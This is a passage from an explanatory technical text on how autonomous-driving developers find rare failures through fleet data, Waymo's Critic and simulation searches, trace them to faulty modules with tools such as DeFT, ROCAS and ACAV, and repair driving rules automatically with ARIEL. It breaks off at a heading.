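Nobody can watch all the recordings from a large fleet. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) describes an older method in which engineers searched the data for moments such as a safety driver taking over. Raquel Urtasun is the founder and chief executive of Waabi, so she has an interest in presenting this method as outdated, but it clearly doesn't scale.

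Tesla automated part of the selection with triggers, which are engineer-written conditions that make a car save a clip. A trigger might, for example, save the last ten seconds when the driver brakes hard even though the network detects no obstacle. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that Tesla's cars were running 221 triggers in 2021. Triggers are easy to run and understand, but each one finds only the kind of event an engineer thought of.

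Tesla combined the triggers with shadow mode, in which a new network makes predictions in customers' cars without controlling anything. Engineers look for wrong predictions, turn them into tests, collect similar examples, and train the network again. Tesla went through this loop seven times for one release of Autopilot and ended up with a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects. The labels came from human annotators, radar, and large networks that were too slow to run in a car.

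In a car with a human driver, shadow mode checks the software's choice against what the driver did, with almost no extra effort. A robotaxi has no driver, so the silent version can be compared only with the version that is driving. If both would pass the school bus, there's no difference to record. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, meaning that the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the tested software's choices. If the silent network would have changed lanes, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have braked in time.

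Waymo's Critic replaces much of this hand-written selection with a trained model. Waymo first adapts its foundation model, the large network behind its whole system, into a "teacher" version of the Critic that analyses driving in detail. The teacher takes too much computing power to run on hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo uses its output to train smaller "student" models, which go through the driving logs and flag problematic events. The Critic evaluates comfort and smoothness as well as safety and compliance with traffic law.

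Training a small model (the student) to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher) is called distillation. It saves a lot of computing, but the student is unlikely to learn about a kind of failure that the teacher never marks. The Critic's judgements affect which recordings are chosen, and they also supply rewards when Waymo trains the Driver in simulation.

### Does the Critic share the Driver's blind spots?

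Because the Critic shares its foundation model with the Driver, it may miss the same things. Suppose engineers insert many kinds of errors into old recordings and find the Critic misses 10% of them (the numbers here are invented). If its mistakes are independent of the Driver's, it will miss about 100 of 1,000 real failures.

But the Driver's failures are concentrated in scenes that it handles badly, so they aren't a random sample of bad driving. If the Critic is weak in the same scenes, it might miss 60% of the failures. The company would then have 400 flagged failures and no direct sign of the other 600. Anyone who trusted the 10% figure would calculate that the Critic had missed about 44.

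The two models probably share some types of mistakes more than others. If the Driver detected the school bus and its lights but planned a path past it anyway, the Critic has a good chance of catching the error, because it works after the event, without time pressure, and is trained for a different skill. It is less likely to detect a stop arm that the shared model barely detects. The readable list of objects that Waymo's model produces helps the Critic spot a bad plan, but the Critic will also miss a bus that isn't on the list.

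CriticVLA, a research system presented in *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), takes the sharing further by using one model to draft a path, evaluate it and refine it. This relies on the second pass catching what the first missed, which seems reasonable for a poorly planned path but less so for an object the model never recognised.

Waymo cites the risk of a driver "grading its own homework", which is a good reason to have a Critic but doesn't answer the objection about how independent the Critic is. Waymo's better defence is that the Critic isn't the only check. Riders and residents also report problems, and Waymo (2025) applies twelve criteria before a release because it holds that no single metric can establish safety.

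Waymo presumably has the data to settle the dispute. It could take failures that came to light in other ways, such as through complaints, police reports or school bus video, and count how many the Critic had already flagged. If the Critic had flagged 20 out of 50, its detection rate would be about 40%. If it had flagged 400 failures in total, the true number would be around 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000.

This estimate would probably overstate the Critic's performance, because people tend to report conspicuous failures, which are likely to be easier for software to find. It would still be far more informative than a test with inserted errors. Neither of Waymo's two accounts of the Critic includes such a figure or any other measure of what it misses.

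### Three questions for a search in simulation

Driving records contain only what has already happened. According to Urtasun, human drivers have a life-threatening crash about once every 10 million miles and a fatal one about once every 100 million. A truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so 1,000 trucks would need at least a year to drive the average distance between fatal crashes. Simulation lets engineers look for dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road or hurting anyone.

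Simulation also allows closed-loop tests, in which the software's choices change what happens next. If the simulated car brakes, the car behind has to brake as well. Engineers can use these tests to check whether a safe outcome depended on luck. For example, they can take the recording of the robotaxi that passed the school bus, add a child at the kerb, and run the scene again.

Anthony Corso, a Stanford researcher who surveyed the search methods with colleagues, compares them to playing a video game in reverse, where crashing wins. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) explains that a search can aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Finding any failure is a reasonable goal for aircraft, where engineers hope there are none. In city traffic, that goal is too easy because some unlikely combination of events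 will always cause a crash. Only two of the nine available tools that Corso and his colleagues found did more than look for any failure.

The plainest method is random sampling, in which engineers draw traffic situations at the rate at which they occur on the road, run them, and count the failures. The trouble is the number of runs. O'Kelly and colleagues give the rule that estimating a small probability $p$ to within a relative error $\epsilon$ takes roughly

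$$N\approx\frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

runs. If a failure happens in one run out of 100,000 and the estimate should be accurate to about 10%, that makes 10 million runs, of which about 9,999,900 show nothing going wrong.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way in which a system can fail. Researchers first used it on software that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 25 miles per hour. The search program doesn't control the car. It controls the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors:

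1. At each time step, the program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how far the sensors misjudge the pedestrian's position and speed.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian and passes the distorted measurements to the car's software, which reacts as it normally would.
3. The program receives a reward for the step.
4. When the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out, the scene starts again, and the program adjusts its choices to collect more reward.

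The adjustment uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error with a numerical reward. Here the traffic learns and the car stays the same. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian}\\ -10000-1000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the chosen behaviour is. A pedestrian who keeps walking at a steady pace, with perfect sensors, has $M=0$ and costs nothing. With natural logarithms, an action with $M=1$ costs 0.69 and one with $M=9$ costs 2.30. The huge penalty for a scene without a collision forces the program to find a crash, and the small penalties push it towards a crash that needs as little strange behaviour as possible.

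In the first scene, the highest-reward crash had a total of −62, because the pedestrian had to turn towards the car. In the second, the pedestrian started further from the road and was hit while walking almost normally, so the total was only −1.7. The car's software, a simple driver model that Koren and colleagues admit is not safe, ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, which left it too little time to stop. They could immediately name the remedy, which was to make the car watch for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

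A third scene, with two pedestrians, again ended with a pedestrian moving into the car's path. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in the first and third scenes, so those crashes gave engineers nothing to fix. The program found them because it was searching for any collision. Koren and colleagues concluded that, to find useful failures, it should search for collisions for which the car is responsible. That requires a formal definition of blame, so the oracle problem also arises in simulation, even for crashes.

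They also compared reinforcement learning with tree search, an older method that explores branching sequences of actions. In the first scene, reinforcement learning needed about 800,000 simulator steps, against 491 million for tree search. But they multiplied the average step count for tree search by 100 to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, tree search needed about six times as many steps as reinforcement learning in the first scene, and it reached a collision sooner in the second. The more solid result is that reinforcement learning found more probable crashes in all three scenes.

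Adaptive stress testing often finds the same crash repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it also tends towards crashes that no driver could have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a variant that looks for failures in one system that don't occur in another, which would suit comparing an old software version with a new one.

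### Making dangerous traffic more common

Importance sampling estimates how probable failure is without wasting most of the runs on uneventful driving. Engineers make dangerous traffic artificially common, then correct for having done so. If $p_0(X)$ is the probability of situation $X$ in ordinary traffic and $p_\theta(X)$ its probability in the altered traffic, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{X_i\text{ is dangerous}\}$$

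The last factor is 1 for a dangerous run and 0 for any other. If a situation occurs 20 times as often in the altered traffic as in real traffic, each dangerous run with that situation counts as one twentieth of a run.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned drivers on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with five other cars, which they had trained to imitate recorded human drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a very small threshold. Their program ran a batch of situations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, made situations like those more common, and repeated.

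For the first driver, which relied mainly on lidar, the estimated probability of the rarest kind of event from 1.3 million random runs was about 12 in a million. With 100,000 runs, random sampling and importance sampling both gave estimates of about 20 in a million, but the standard error was 14 in a million for random sampling and 9 in a million for importance sampling. The altered traffic produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs, depending on the threshold. For the second driver, which used camera images, it produced up to 18 times as many.

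These gains are useful but modest. For the first driver, the search for the right traffic took 100 batches of 5,000 runs, and most of the gain disappears once those half a million runs are counted. The second driver needed only 20,000 preparatory runs, which makes the method look more practical.

The altered traffic boxed the car in, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. It also caused many sideswipes, because a search program exploits flaws in the measure it uses. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, and a car's side is closer to its centre than its front or rear is, so sideswipes counted as more dangerous than they should have.

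Simulated cars that are set up to crash into the tested vehicle will usually succeed, so their behaviour needs limits. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the other drivers close to the human behaviour they were modelled on. Tighter limits make the failures more believable but rule out some strange behaviour that occurs on real roads.

### Generated worlds

These searches rearrange cars and pedestrians that engineers have already modelled, but generative models can add things that no fleet has recorded. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes the Waymo World Model, which Waymo adapted from a general video-generating model. It produces camera images and lidar data, and its scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential area.

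Engineers can control the model by changing what the car does in a recorded event, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing the weather and the scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what the car's sensors would have detected. Someone investigating the school bus failure could presumably simulate the same street at dusk, in rain, with the bus facing the other way.

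Engineers can't tell from a generated scene how likely it is to happen on a real road. If the car fails to stop for an elephant, they learn that it can fail, but not whether they should work on that fault before a more ordinary one. Waymo announced the model without any benchmark results or independent evaluation, so outsiders also can't tell how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on a road.

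### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

A car can pass every simulated test and still fail on the street if the simulated sensors make a stop arm look clearer than it does in reality. If they make it look less clear, engineers will spend time on failures that don't exist. Waabi has gone further than its competitors in quantifying this difference, and reports that its simulator, Waabi World, is 99.7% realistic.

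To calculate the score, Waabi rebuilds a recorded drive in the simulator, with the same vehicles, weather and road. The same version of the software then drives the simulated truck, and Waabi compares the truck's path with the one that the real truck took:

$$\text{realism score}=(1-\text{average relative distance})\times 100$$

In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says that when a truck drives 30 metres in one second, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. That is 0.33% of the distance driven, which gives the 99.7% figure.

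Waabi compares snippets of about 20 seconds, because no simulator can match reality for very long. At 30 metres per second, a truck covers 600 metres in that time. If the error stayed at 0.3% of the distance, the simulated truck would end up 1.8 metres, or about half a lane, from the real one. Waabi hasn't said how the error grows within a snippet, so this estimate may be too pessimistic.

Comparing pairs of drives is better than comparing statistics, which can match even when the causes differ. Urtasun gives the example of a simulator in which trucks brake hard as often as real ones do. The simulated trucks might brake because the software falsely detects pedestrians in crowds, and the real ones because it mistakes shredded tyres for obstacles. An engineer relying on the simulation would then look for the wrong fault.

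Statistical comparison is still useful because human drivers can react to the same situation in several sensible ways. A benchmark that required the exact recorded path would penalise simulated drivers for choosing a different one. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse describes WOSAC, a benchmark for simulated traffic that instead compares the distributions of features such as speed.

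Waabi's score is an average, so it can hide a large error in a single run. A score of 99.7% could mean that every run was off by 0.3%, or that 99 runs out of 100 matched perfectly and one was off by 30%. That one run might be the only one with an emergency. The five examples Waabi published, which scored between 99.0% and 99.8%, all show lane changes and merging. A paired test also requires a real drive for comparison, so it can't cover crashes that nobody is willing to stage.

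Urtasun called the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, called it a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details. Shotton's view seems fairer. The score supports using Waabi World to test ordinary motorway driving, but gives much less support for using it to test emergencies.

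Others object to the whole approach. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* quotes Missy Cummings, who calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate such models. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied by citing its safety record, including a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers over 127 million miles. That record is good evidence about the cars' safety and suggests that the simulator has at least not made them unsafe, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in situations the cars haven't met.

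### Why rare events are hard to find anywhere

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes much of the difficulty to two facts together, that dangerous events are rare and that a traffic situation has many variables. If the weather, the light, the speed of the car behind and seven other conditions can each take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. Nearly all of them are harmless, and the harmful ones may not be close together, so finding one doesn't necessarily lead to the next.

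Rarity also affects programs that learn to recognise danger, because almost all their training data shows safe driving. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, note that existing programs therefore tend to be overcautious or to miss dangerous events. They train theirs in stages, increasing the share of dangerous examples at each stage.

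A bigger fleet encounters rare failures on the road sooner. One car would take centuries to encounter a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles, but a fleet that drives a few million miles a week would encounter it about once a month. But the public then encounters the failure before the engineers do, and somebody still has to notice it.

A simulator can produce any number of dangerous situations, but only from its model of how people and vehicles behave. Engineers fit that model to recorded traffic, in which the rarest behaviour hardly appears, so its estimates are least reliable for the events the search is meant to find. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate, although a search can still find real weaknesses when the model is wrong.

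Some common failures go undetected because nobody set the test to look for them. Adaptive stress testing set to find any collision could run for years on a street with a stopped school bus. It would report the runs in which the car hit a child and discard the far more numerous runs in which the car broke the law but hit nobody.

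## Tracing a failure to its cause

After a critic or a search program flags a failure, engineers still have to find the fault that caused it. A recording of a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus shows what the car did, but not which module (a separate part of a modular system) was at fault.

Ordinary debugging tools don't help much. One common technique compares the lines of code that run in passing and failing tests, since a line that runs only in failing tests is suspicious. As Shaw and colleagues explain, most modules of a driving system run in every test, so the comparison barely narrows the search. A driving failure also rarely stops the program, so there is usually no error message pointing to a line of code.

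Tracing a failure also means checking a lot of data. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* that each module in Apollo usually runs at least ten times a second, so a test of one to two minutes produces at least 600 to 1,200 outputs per module. A single planning output can contain over a thousand numbers. Experienced researchers on their team often took half a day or a full day to understand one recording.

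Errors also spread from one module to the next. Suppose perception places a parked van half a metre too far to the left. The planner steers right, the cameras record the street from a different angle, and this partly causes perception's next error. By the time the car hits something, the outputs of several modules may look wrong. But many errors, such as failing to detect a distant car for a tenth of a second, do no harm, so an error found in the recording isn't necessarily the cause of the crash.

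### Three errors before one collision

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Wan and colleagues summarise the US accident investigators' report:

| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Perception detected the woman but classified her as a stationary vehicle |
| 1.5 s | Perception classified her as an unknown stationary object, now in the car's lane, and the planner drew a path around it |
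| 1.2 s | The software recognised that a collision was likely |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement. Without that record, the prediction module, which estimates where other road users will go, could not determine that she was crossing. The planner's path would have avoided a stationary object, but she kept walking.

Perception, prediction and planning all went wrong before the collision. The recording rules out a control failure, because the car followed its planned path. It doesn't show whether the prediction module would have worked with a correct classification, or whether the planner could have handled a pedestrian who crossed there. To find out, engineers have to change one thing and rerun the scene.

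### Making the failure happen again

The same test can produce a failure in one run and not in the next. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Apollo 20 times in a simulated scene where it could cut off another car and hit it. Apollo avoided the collision in 16 runs. Its modules run in parallel, so small differences in timing change which messages the planner has when it computes a path. Of the 6,158 scenes in the study, 187 produced a collision in some runs but not in others.

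Intermittent failures can lead engineers to the wrong cause. If a failure occurs in one run out of five, an engineer who changes something irrelevant has an 80% chance of a clean rerun and may conclude that the change removed the cause. The engineer would need 14 clean runs in a row to bring the probability of getting them by chance below 5%, since $0.8^{14}\approx 0.044$.

One solution is to save the software's exact internal state at the moment of failure. Shaw and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Minnerup and colleagues that lets an engineer reload this state and step through the code with the same values, without driving the whole scene again.

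DeFT does something similar for the planner without altering the driving software. It records the messages between modules and works out afterwards which combination of them the planner used for each path. It then runs the planner alone on those messages and checks that it produces the same path. This works because Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input. Huai and colleagues reproduced 658 collision failures this way and cut the time to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

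DeFT shows that the planner draws a bad path from a given set of messages, but not whether the messages were correct. If the Uber crash were replayed this way, the planner would draw the same path around a supposedly stationary object every time, although the object was a person walking.

### Removing vehicles from the scene

A simulated street may contain a dozen vehicles, most of which have nothing to do with the failure. Arcaini, Zhang and Ishikawa (2022), whose method Shaw and colleagues also describe, remove one vehicle and run the scene again. If the failure still occurs, they leave the vehicle out. Otherwise, they put it back. They repeat this with the other vehicles until only those needed for the failure to occur remain.

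Vehicles also affect one another, which complicates the method. Removing a slow car may let the car behind it reach the junction sooner, so the failure can disappear even though the slow car never came near the tested car.

The result is a trigger, something in the scene that sets off the failure, but not yet the fault in the software. If the robotaxi passes the school bus only when there's a van in the next lane, the van may be hiding the stop arm. Engineers then know where to look, but they still have to find out why the software drove on when it couldn't detect the arm.

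### Replacing one module's output

Wan and colleagues automated counterfactual tests, which address what-if questions like those the Uber crash raises. A simulator has the true position of every road user, so it can supply the output that a perfect perception module would have produced. Their program reruns the failed scene with this output in place of the module's actual output. If the car no longer crashes, the perception errors were a cause of the crash.

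The simulator can replace prediction, localisation and control in the same way, but there is no perfect planner to substitute. The program therefore first replaces every module except the planner. If the failure still occurs, the planner is at fault. If not, the program replaces the other modules one at a time, starting with perception.

In a case like the Uber crash, the order of the tests would affect which error the program reports. Correct perception would probably have prevented the collision, but a correct prediction might have too, even with the wrong classification. Because the program tests perception first, it would report the perception error and stop before testing prediction.

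The program then looks for the last moment when correct output could still have prevented the crash. It reruns the scene with perception corrected only from the halfway point on. If the car avoids the crash, the program tries a later starting point. If not, it tries an earlier one. Each rerun halves the remaining range, so about ten reruns are enough for 1,000 outputs.

Wan and colleagues tested the program on eight real bugs in Apollo. It identified the right module and output every time, taking two to four minutes for the planning bugs and 17 minutes for the only perception bug. But seven of the eight bugs were in the planner, so always choosing the planner would have identified the right module 88% of the time.

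The tests with planted faults are more informative because they cover all five modules. The program again identified the right module every time, and it missed the right output only once, for a fault in the control module. It took an average of 3 to 20 minutes, depending on the module.

Finding the faulty output also makes comparing code lines useful again, because engineers can compare one bad run of the planner with one good run. For one of the real bugs, this narrowed 400,000 lines of code to 53. The car had been stopping for two obstacles entirely outside its lane, and the 53 lines included the check for enough room to pass.

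The method assumes that only one module is faulty. Wan and colleagues defend this by arguing that if one bug rarely causes a failure, two independent bugs will almost never cause one together. That is reasonable, but driving errors often aren't independent because they share a cause. Darkness or heavy rain can make perception miss an object and put the planner in a situation it handles badly. If the crash requires both errors, correcting either one will prevent it, and the program will report only one of them. If either error is enough to cause the crash, correcting one module won't prevent it.

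A perfect substitute can also be unrealistically good. If it detects a pedestrian earlier than any real sensor could, even a poor planner will have time to stop. The program would then identify perception as the cause, although fixing the planner might be better.

### Changing the scene and the settings

A driving system has many numerical settings, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle. Apollo has 1,114. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for the setting that contributed to an accident:

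1. ROCAS rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users.
2. It changes the scene as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. The road user or object that it had to change is the trigger.
3. It compares the messages between modules in the run with the accident and the run without it. The module whose messages first differ by more than the usual noise is the suspect.
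4. It restores the original scene and changes the suspect module's settings as little as possible until the accident disappears.

Until shortly before the accident, the car must behave almost exactly as it did originally. Otherwise, the search could prevent every collision by never letting the car move.

In one type of accident, Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, and it hit a car that was moving at 0.98. ROCAS found that the accident disappeared if the other car was slightly faster or if the threshold was 0.50. An engineer can see from this result that Apollo went wrong by treating the slow car as stationary.

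Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. It found a responsible setting for ten of the types. The other two, which covered seven accidents, happened because the software lacked features, such as the ability to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side. Knowing the suspect module reduced the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average. A search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours.

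However, changing a setting can prevent an accident even when that setting isn't the underlying fault. LAV, a research driving system, braked whenever a network put the probability that it should brake at roughly 10% or more. In one type of accident, it stopped suddenly because of an underlying fault: the network was reading the wrong traffic light. ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the threshold to 90%, but then the car might also drive through a red light that did apply to it when the network was 85% sure that it should brake.

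Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slight variations of the original scenes, and every change improved the success rate. But variations of an accident scene are unlikely to show how the car behaves at an ordinary red light. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ROCAS can help adjust a setting but doesn't fix the fault, and that a person must still work out why the setting mattered.

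Rebuilding the scene of a real-road failure is another problem. ROCAS takes the positions of other vehicles from the car's own records. If perception never detected a cyclist, they will also be missing from the simulation unless someone adds them from the raw sensor data.

### Finding the cause in a recording

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) avoids reruns by using the later part of the recording. If the software predicted that another car would stop, the following seconds show whether it did. ACAV checks in turn whether the software ignored the vehicle the car later hit, predicted that vehicle's path wrongly, made a bad decision about overtaking or giving way, or planned an unsafe speed. If none of these applies, it checks whether the car failed to follow its own plan, for example by skidding.

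In one simulated accident, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it hadn't correctly predicted the path of a second vehicle. By the time it predicted that path correctly, the car was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle, which left about 1.3 seconds. The car correctly decided to give way but still crashed. ACAV cut the 17-second recording to 4 seconds and listed the wrong prediction, the decision to overtake and the car's skidding.

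Across 110 simulated accidents, ACAV removed 62% of the recorded material before the crash while keeping 94% of the frames that mattered. It found at least one cause in 103 of the accidents. But every accident took place in simulated rain or snow, so "out of control" was among the causes in all 103 and therefore doesn't help engineers tell one fault from another.

Sun and colleagues also planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 accident recordings. ACAV was right in 96% of the recordings with prediction faults and 86% of those with planning faults. Planning faults were harder to trace because they often led to two or three related errors at once. ACAV counted an error as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others, so it could overlook a brief early error that led to a long series of later ones.

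None of ACAV's five categories covers perception errors, so in a case like the Uber crash it would probably report a wrong prediction, which is accurate but not the original error. ACAV also doesn't rerun the scene, so it can't confirm that correcting the error would have prevented the accident. It is still a quick way to choose which seconds and modules to test counterfactually.

### How much research there is

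These methods come from a small field. Shaw and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield, searched for research on debugging driving systems and retrieved 6,641 papers. They screened the 2,000 that the database ranked most relevant and found that only 15 were about debugging. Their review describes only three of those as trying to repair the fault. They also found no tool that could automatically trace a driving failure to the faulty lines of code.

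The search may have missed some papers, since nobody checked the other 4,641. It probably didn't miss many, because all ten starting papers ranked in the top 1,300. The more important limits are that the study covers only modular systems and ends in February 2025, so it doesn't include DeFT. It also leaves out general methods for repairing neural networks.

The accuracy figures also come from a narrow set of tests. Wan, Feng and Sun and their colleagues all ran their tests in simulation, mainly on version 7.0 of Apollo. Feng and colleagues explain that companies usually keep accident data from real vehicles to themselves. Waymo or Tesla may have much better diagnostic tools, but outsiders have no figures to judge them by.

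Such tools may or may not speed up the work, depending also on the people who use them. Shaw and colleagues cite Parnin and Orso (2011), who found that lists of suspicious code don't always reduce repair time for ordinary software. Wan and colleagues compared their program's running time with their own estimate of how long the manual work takes, so they didn't measure how much sooner an engineer would finish the repair.

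### When there is no module to blame

An end-to-end system may have no separate perception or prediction output that engineers can replace with a correct one. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS could still identify the object that triggered a failure in such a system, but not the module or setting responsible. Engineers can also remove vehicles, change the light or move the school bus, then check whether the car stops. These tests show them which scenes cause the failure, but little about what inside the network causes it.

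Some methods divide responsibility for an output among the network's inputs. One of them, SHAP, scores each input by how much it contributed. Li and colleagues (2023) used such scores to explain the failures of a lane-changing model. More than one set of scores could be valid for the same decision, so they chose the set that spread responsibility most evenly. This convention is sensible, but it means the scores partly reflect the researchers' choice.

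The fault may lie in the training data, for example if it included too few examples of school buses at dusk. Engineers can count the examples, but a low count doesn't prove that the shortage caused the failure. To test that, they have to add examples, retrain the network and see whether the failure disappears, which is also how they would repair it.

### Diagnoses written by a model

A vision-language model can analyze a recording and suggest a cause in plain words, such as "low sun hid the flashing lights". This may save an engineer an hour of watching videos. CorrectAD, a research system that retrains end-to-end planners, uses a diagnosing agent to decide what training data to add. But a vision-language model will usually produce a fluent explanation even without enough evidence to support it.

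Video alone often isn't enough to trace a failure to its cause. Wan and colleagues give the example of a car that hits the vehicle in front. Perception may not have detected the vehicle, prediction may not have forecast its braking, the planner may not have included slowing down in its plan, or control may have applied the brakes too late. All four faults can produce the same video, so a model with only the video can't reliably distinguish them. It would also need the messages between modules, which an end-to-end system may not have.

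Little evidence exists about how often such diagnoses are right, and none of the 15 papers in the Sheffield study measures this. In the DriveJudge test, GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning was no better than guessing even at the easier task of ranking good driving above bad, though newer models may do better. For now, engineers should treat a written diagnosis as a hypothesis.

Engineers can easily test the low-sun explanation in a simulator by raising the sun, leaving everything else unchanged and running the scene many times. If the car still passes the school bus as often as before, the explanation is wrong. If the car now stops, low sun was part of the trigger, and engineers still have to find out whether the camera couldn't record the lights or the network hadn't learned to recognise them in glare.

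Researchers could test the accuracy of these diagnoses on recordings like Sun and colleagues' 1,206, in which the planted fault is already known. They could give a model only the video, then the video and the messages, and count how often it names the right fault in each case. The difference between the two scores would show how much the diagnosis depends on the messages, which an end-to-end system may not provide.

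## Automatic repair of rules and program code

Once engineers know what caused a failure, the next step is to change the software. In a modular system, the change may be as small as a new threshold, a reordered rule or a corrected line of code, and a program can try such edits automatically. How well this works depends partly on the kinds of changes that real repairs require.

### What human repairs look like

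Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, classified 1,331 repairs that developers made to two open-source driving systems up to November 2023. Of these, 338 were to Apollo and 993 to Autoware. Many of the repairs were small edits. Of the code changes the researchers labelled, 24% altered how one piece of code calls another, 18% altered an "if" condition, and 15% altered the value assigned to a variable.

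One repair changed a single line of code. When messages from the perception system were out of date, the software should have deleted the signals they contained, but it deleted signals from an external source instead. A search program could find this repair by replacing one variable name with another.

Other repairs require knowing how a car should drive. Of the changes, 23% improved path planning, 14% corrected how data passes through the software, and 7% corrected its configuration. The most common changes to driving behavior concerned how the car avoids obstacles (98 cases), stops or parks (88), and manages its speed (76). A developer who makes a car leave more room beside a parked van has to know how much room is enough, which the code doesn't specify.

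These figures probably make repair look easier than it is, because Chen and colleagues included only repairs confined to one file. They also studied changes to code and configuration, so their count probably omits faults that developers fixed by retraining a perception network.

### Searching for better rules

*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) presents ARIEL, a search program that repairs conflicts between driving features that can each work correctly on their own. A car may have separate features for protecting pedestrians, braking for other objects, obeying traffic signs and following the car ahead with cruise control. Cruise control may command the car to speed up while pedestrian protection commands it to brake. A list of integration rules determines which feature gets control at each moment.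 Engineers write these rules by hand, and they may set a threshold wrongly or put a rule in the wrong place.

ARIEL looks for a better list as follows:

1. It runs every test scene in a simulator and scores each safety requirement between −1 and 1. A score of zero or below is a violation, and a lower score is a worse one.
2. It ranks the conditions in the rules by how likely they are to be at fault, giving more weight to those in use at the moment of a severe failure.
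3. It picks a condition at random, favouring the suspicious ones. It then changes a threshold, reverses a comparison, changes an arithmetic sign or moves a rule up or down the list. Sometimes it makes several changes at once.
4. It runs all the scenes again. It stores the new list unless a stored list is at least as good on every requirement and better on one.
5. It picks one of the stored lists and repeats the process until a list passes every scene.

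For a list of rules $\Pi$ and a requirement $r$, the score is

$$\Omega_r(\Pi)=\min_t O(t,r)$$

where $O(t,r)$ is the result for requirement $r$ in scene $t$. A list therefore can't make up for hitting a pedestrian in one scene by driving beautifully in the others. Storing partial repairs helps when a system has several faults, because a list that fixes one of them survives long enough for a later change to fix another.

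### A good repair and a lucky one

Suppose a car has only two rules, and its software follows the first one that applies:

- **Rule A:** if the car ahead is faster than this car, cruise control accelerates.
- **Rule B:** if this car would hit a pedestrian in under two seconds, pedestrian protection brakes.

If neither rule applies, the car keeps its speed. The engineers have three test scenes, and the car fails scene 1 because rule A applies before the software reaches rule B. One possible repair swaps the two rules. Another keeps their order but makes rule A apply only if the car ahead is more than 10 km/h faster.

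| Scene | Car ahead | Time to pedestrian | Original rules | Rules swapped | Rule A needs 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 km/h faster | 1.5 s | Accelerates (wrong) | Brakes | Brakes |
| 2 | 15 km/h faster | No pedestrian | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| 3 | None | 1.5 s | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| 4, not in the tests | 15 km/h faster | 1.5 s | Accelerates (wrong) | Brakes | Accelerates (wrong) |

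Both repairs pass all three tests, and a search program would return whichever it found first. But the new threshold passes only because the car ahead happened to be 5 km/h faster in scene 1. In scene 4, the car still accelerates towards the pedestrian. Researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a patch fits the particular tests but not the requirement behind them.

Adding scene 4 to the tests would rule out every repair that changes only rule A's threshold. The threshold would have to be at least 15 km/h for the car to brake in scene 4, but below 15 km/h for it to accelerate in scene 2. Adding a scene with an empty road would not rule out any of these repairs, although the tests would then exercise every branch of the rules.

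### How well ARIEL worked

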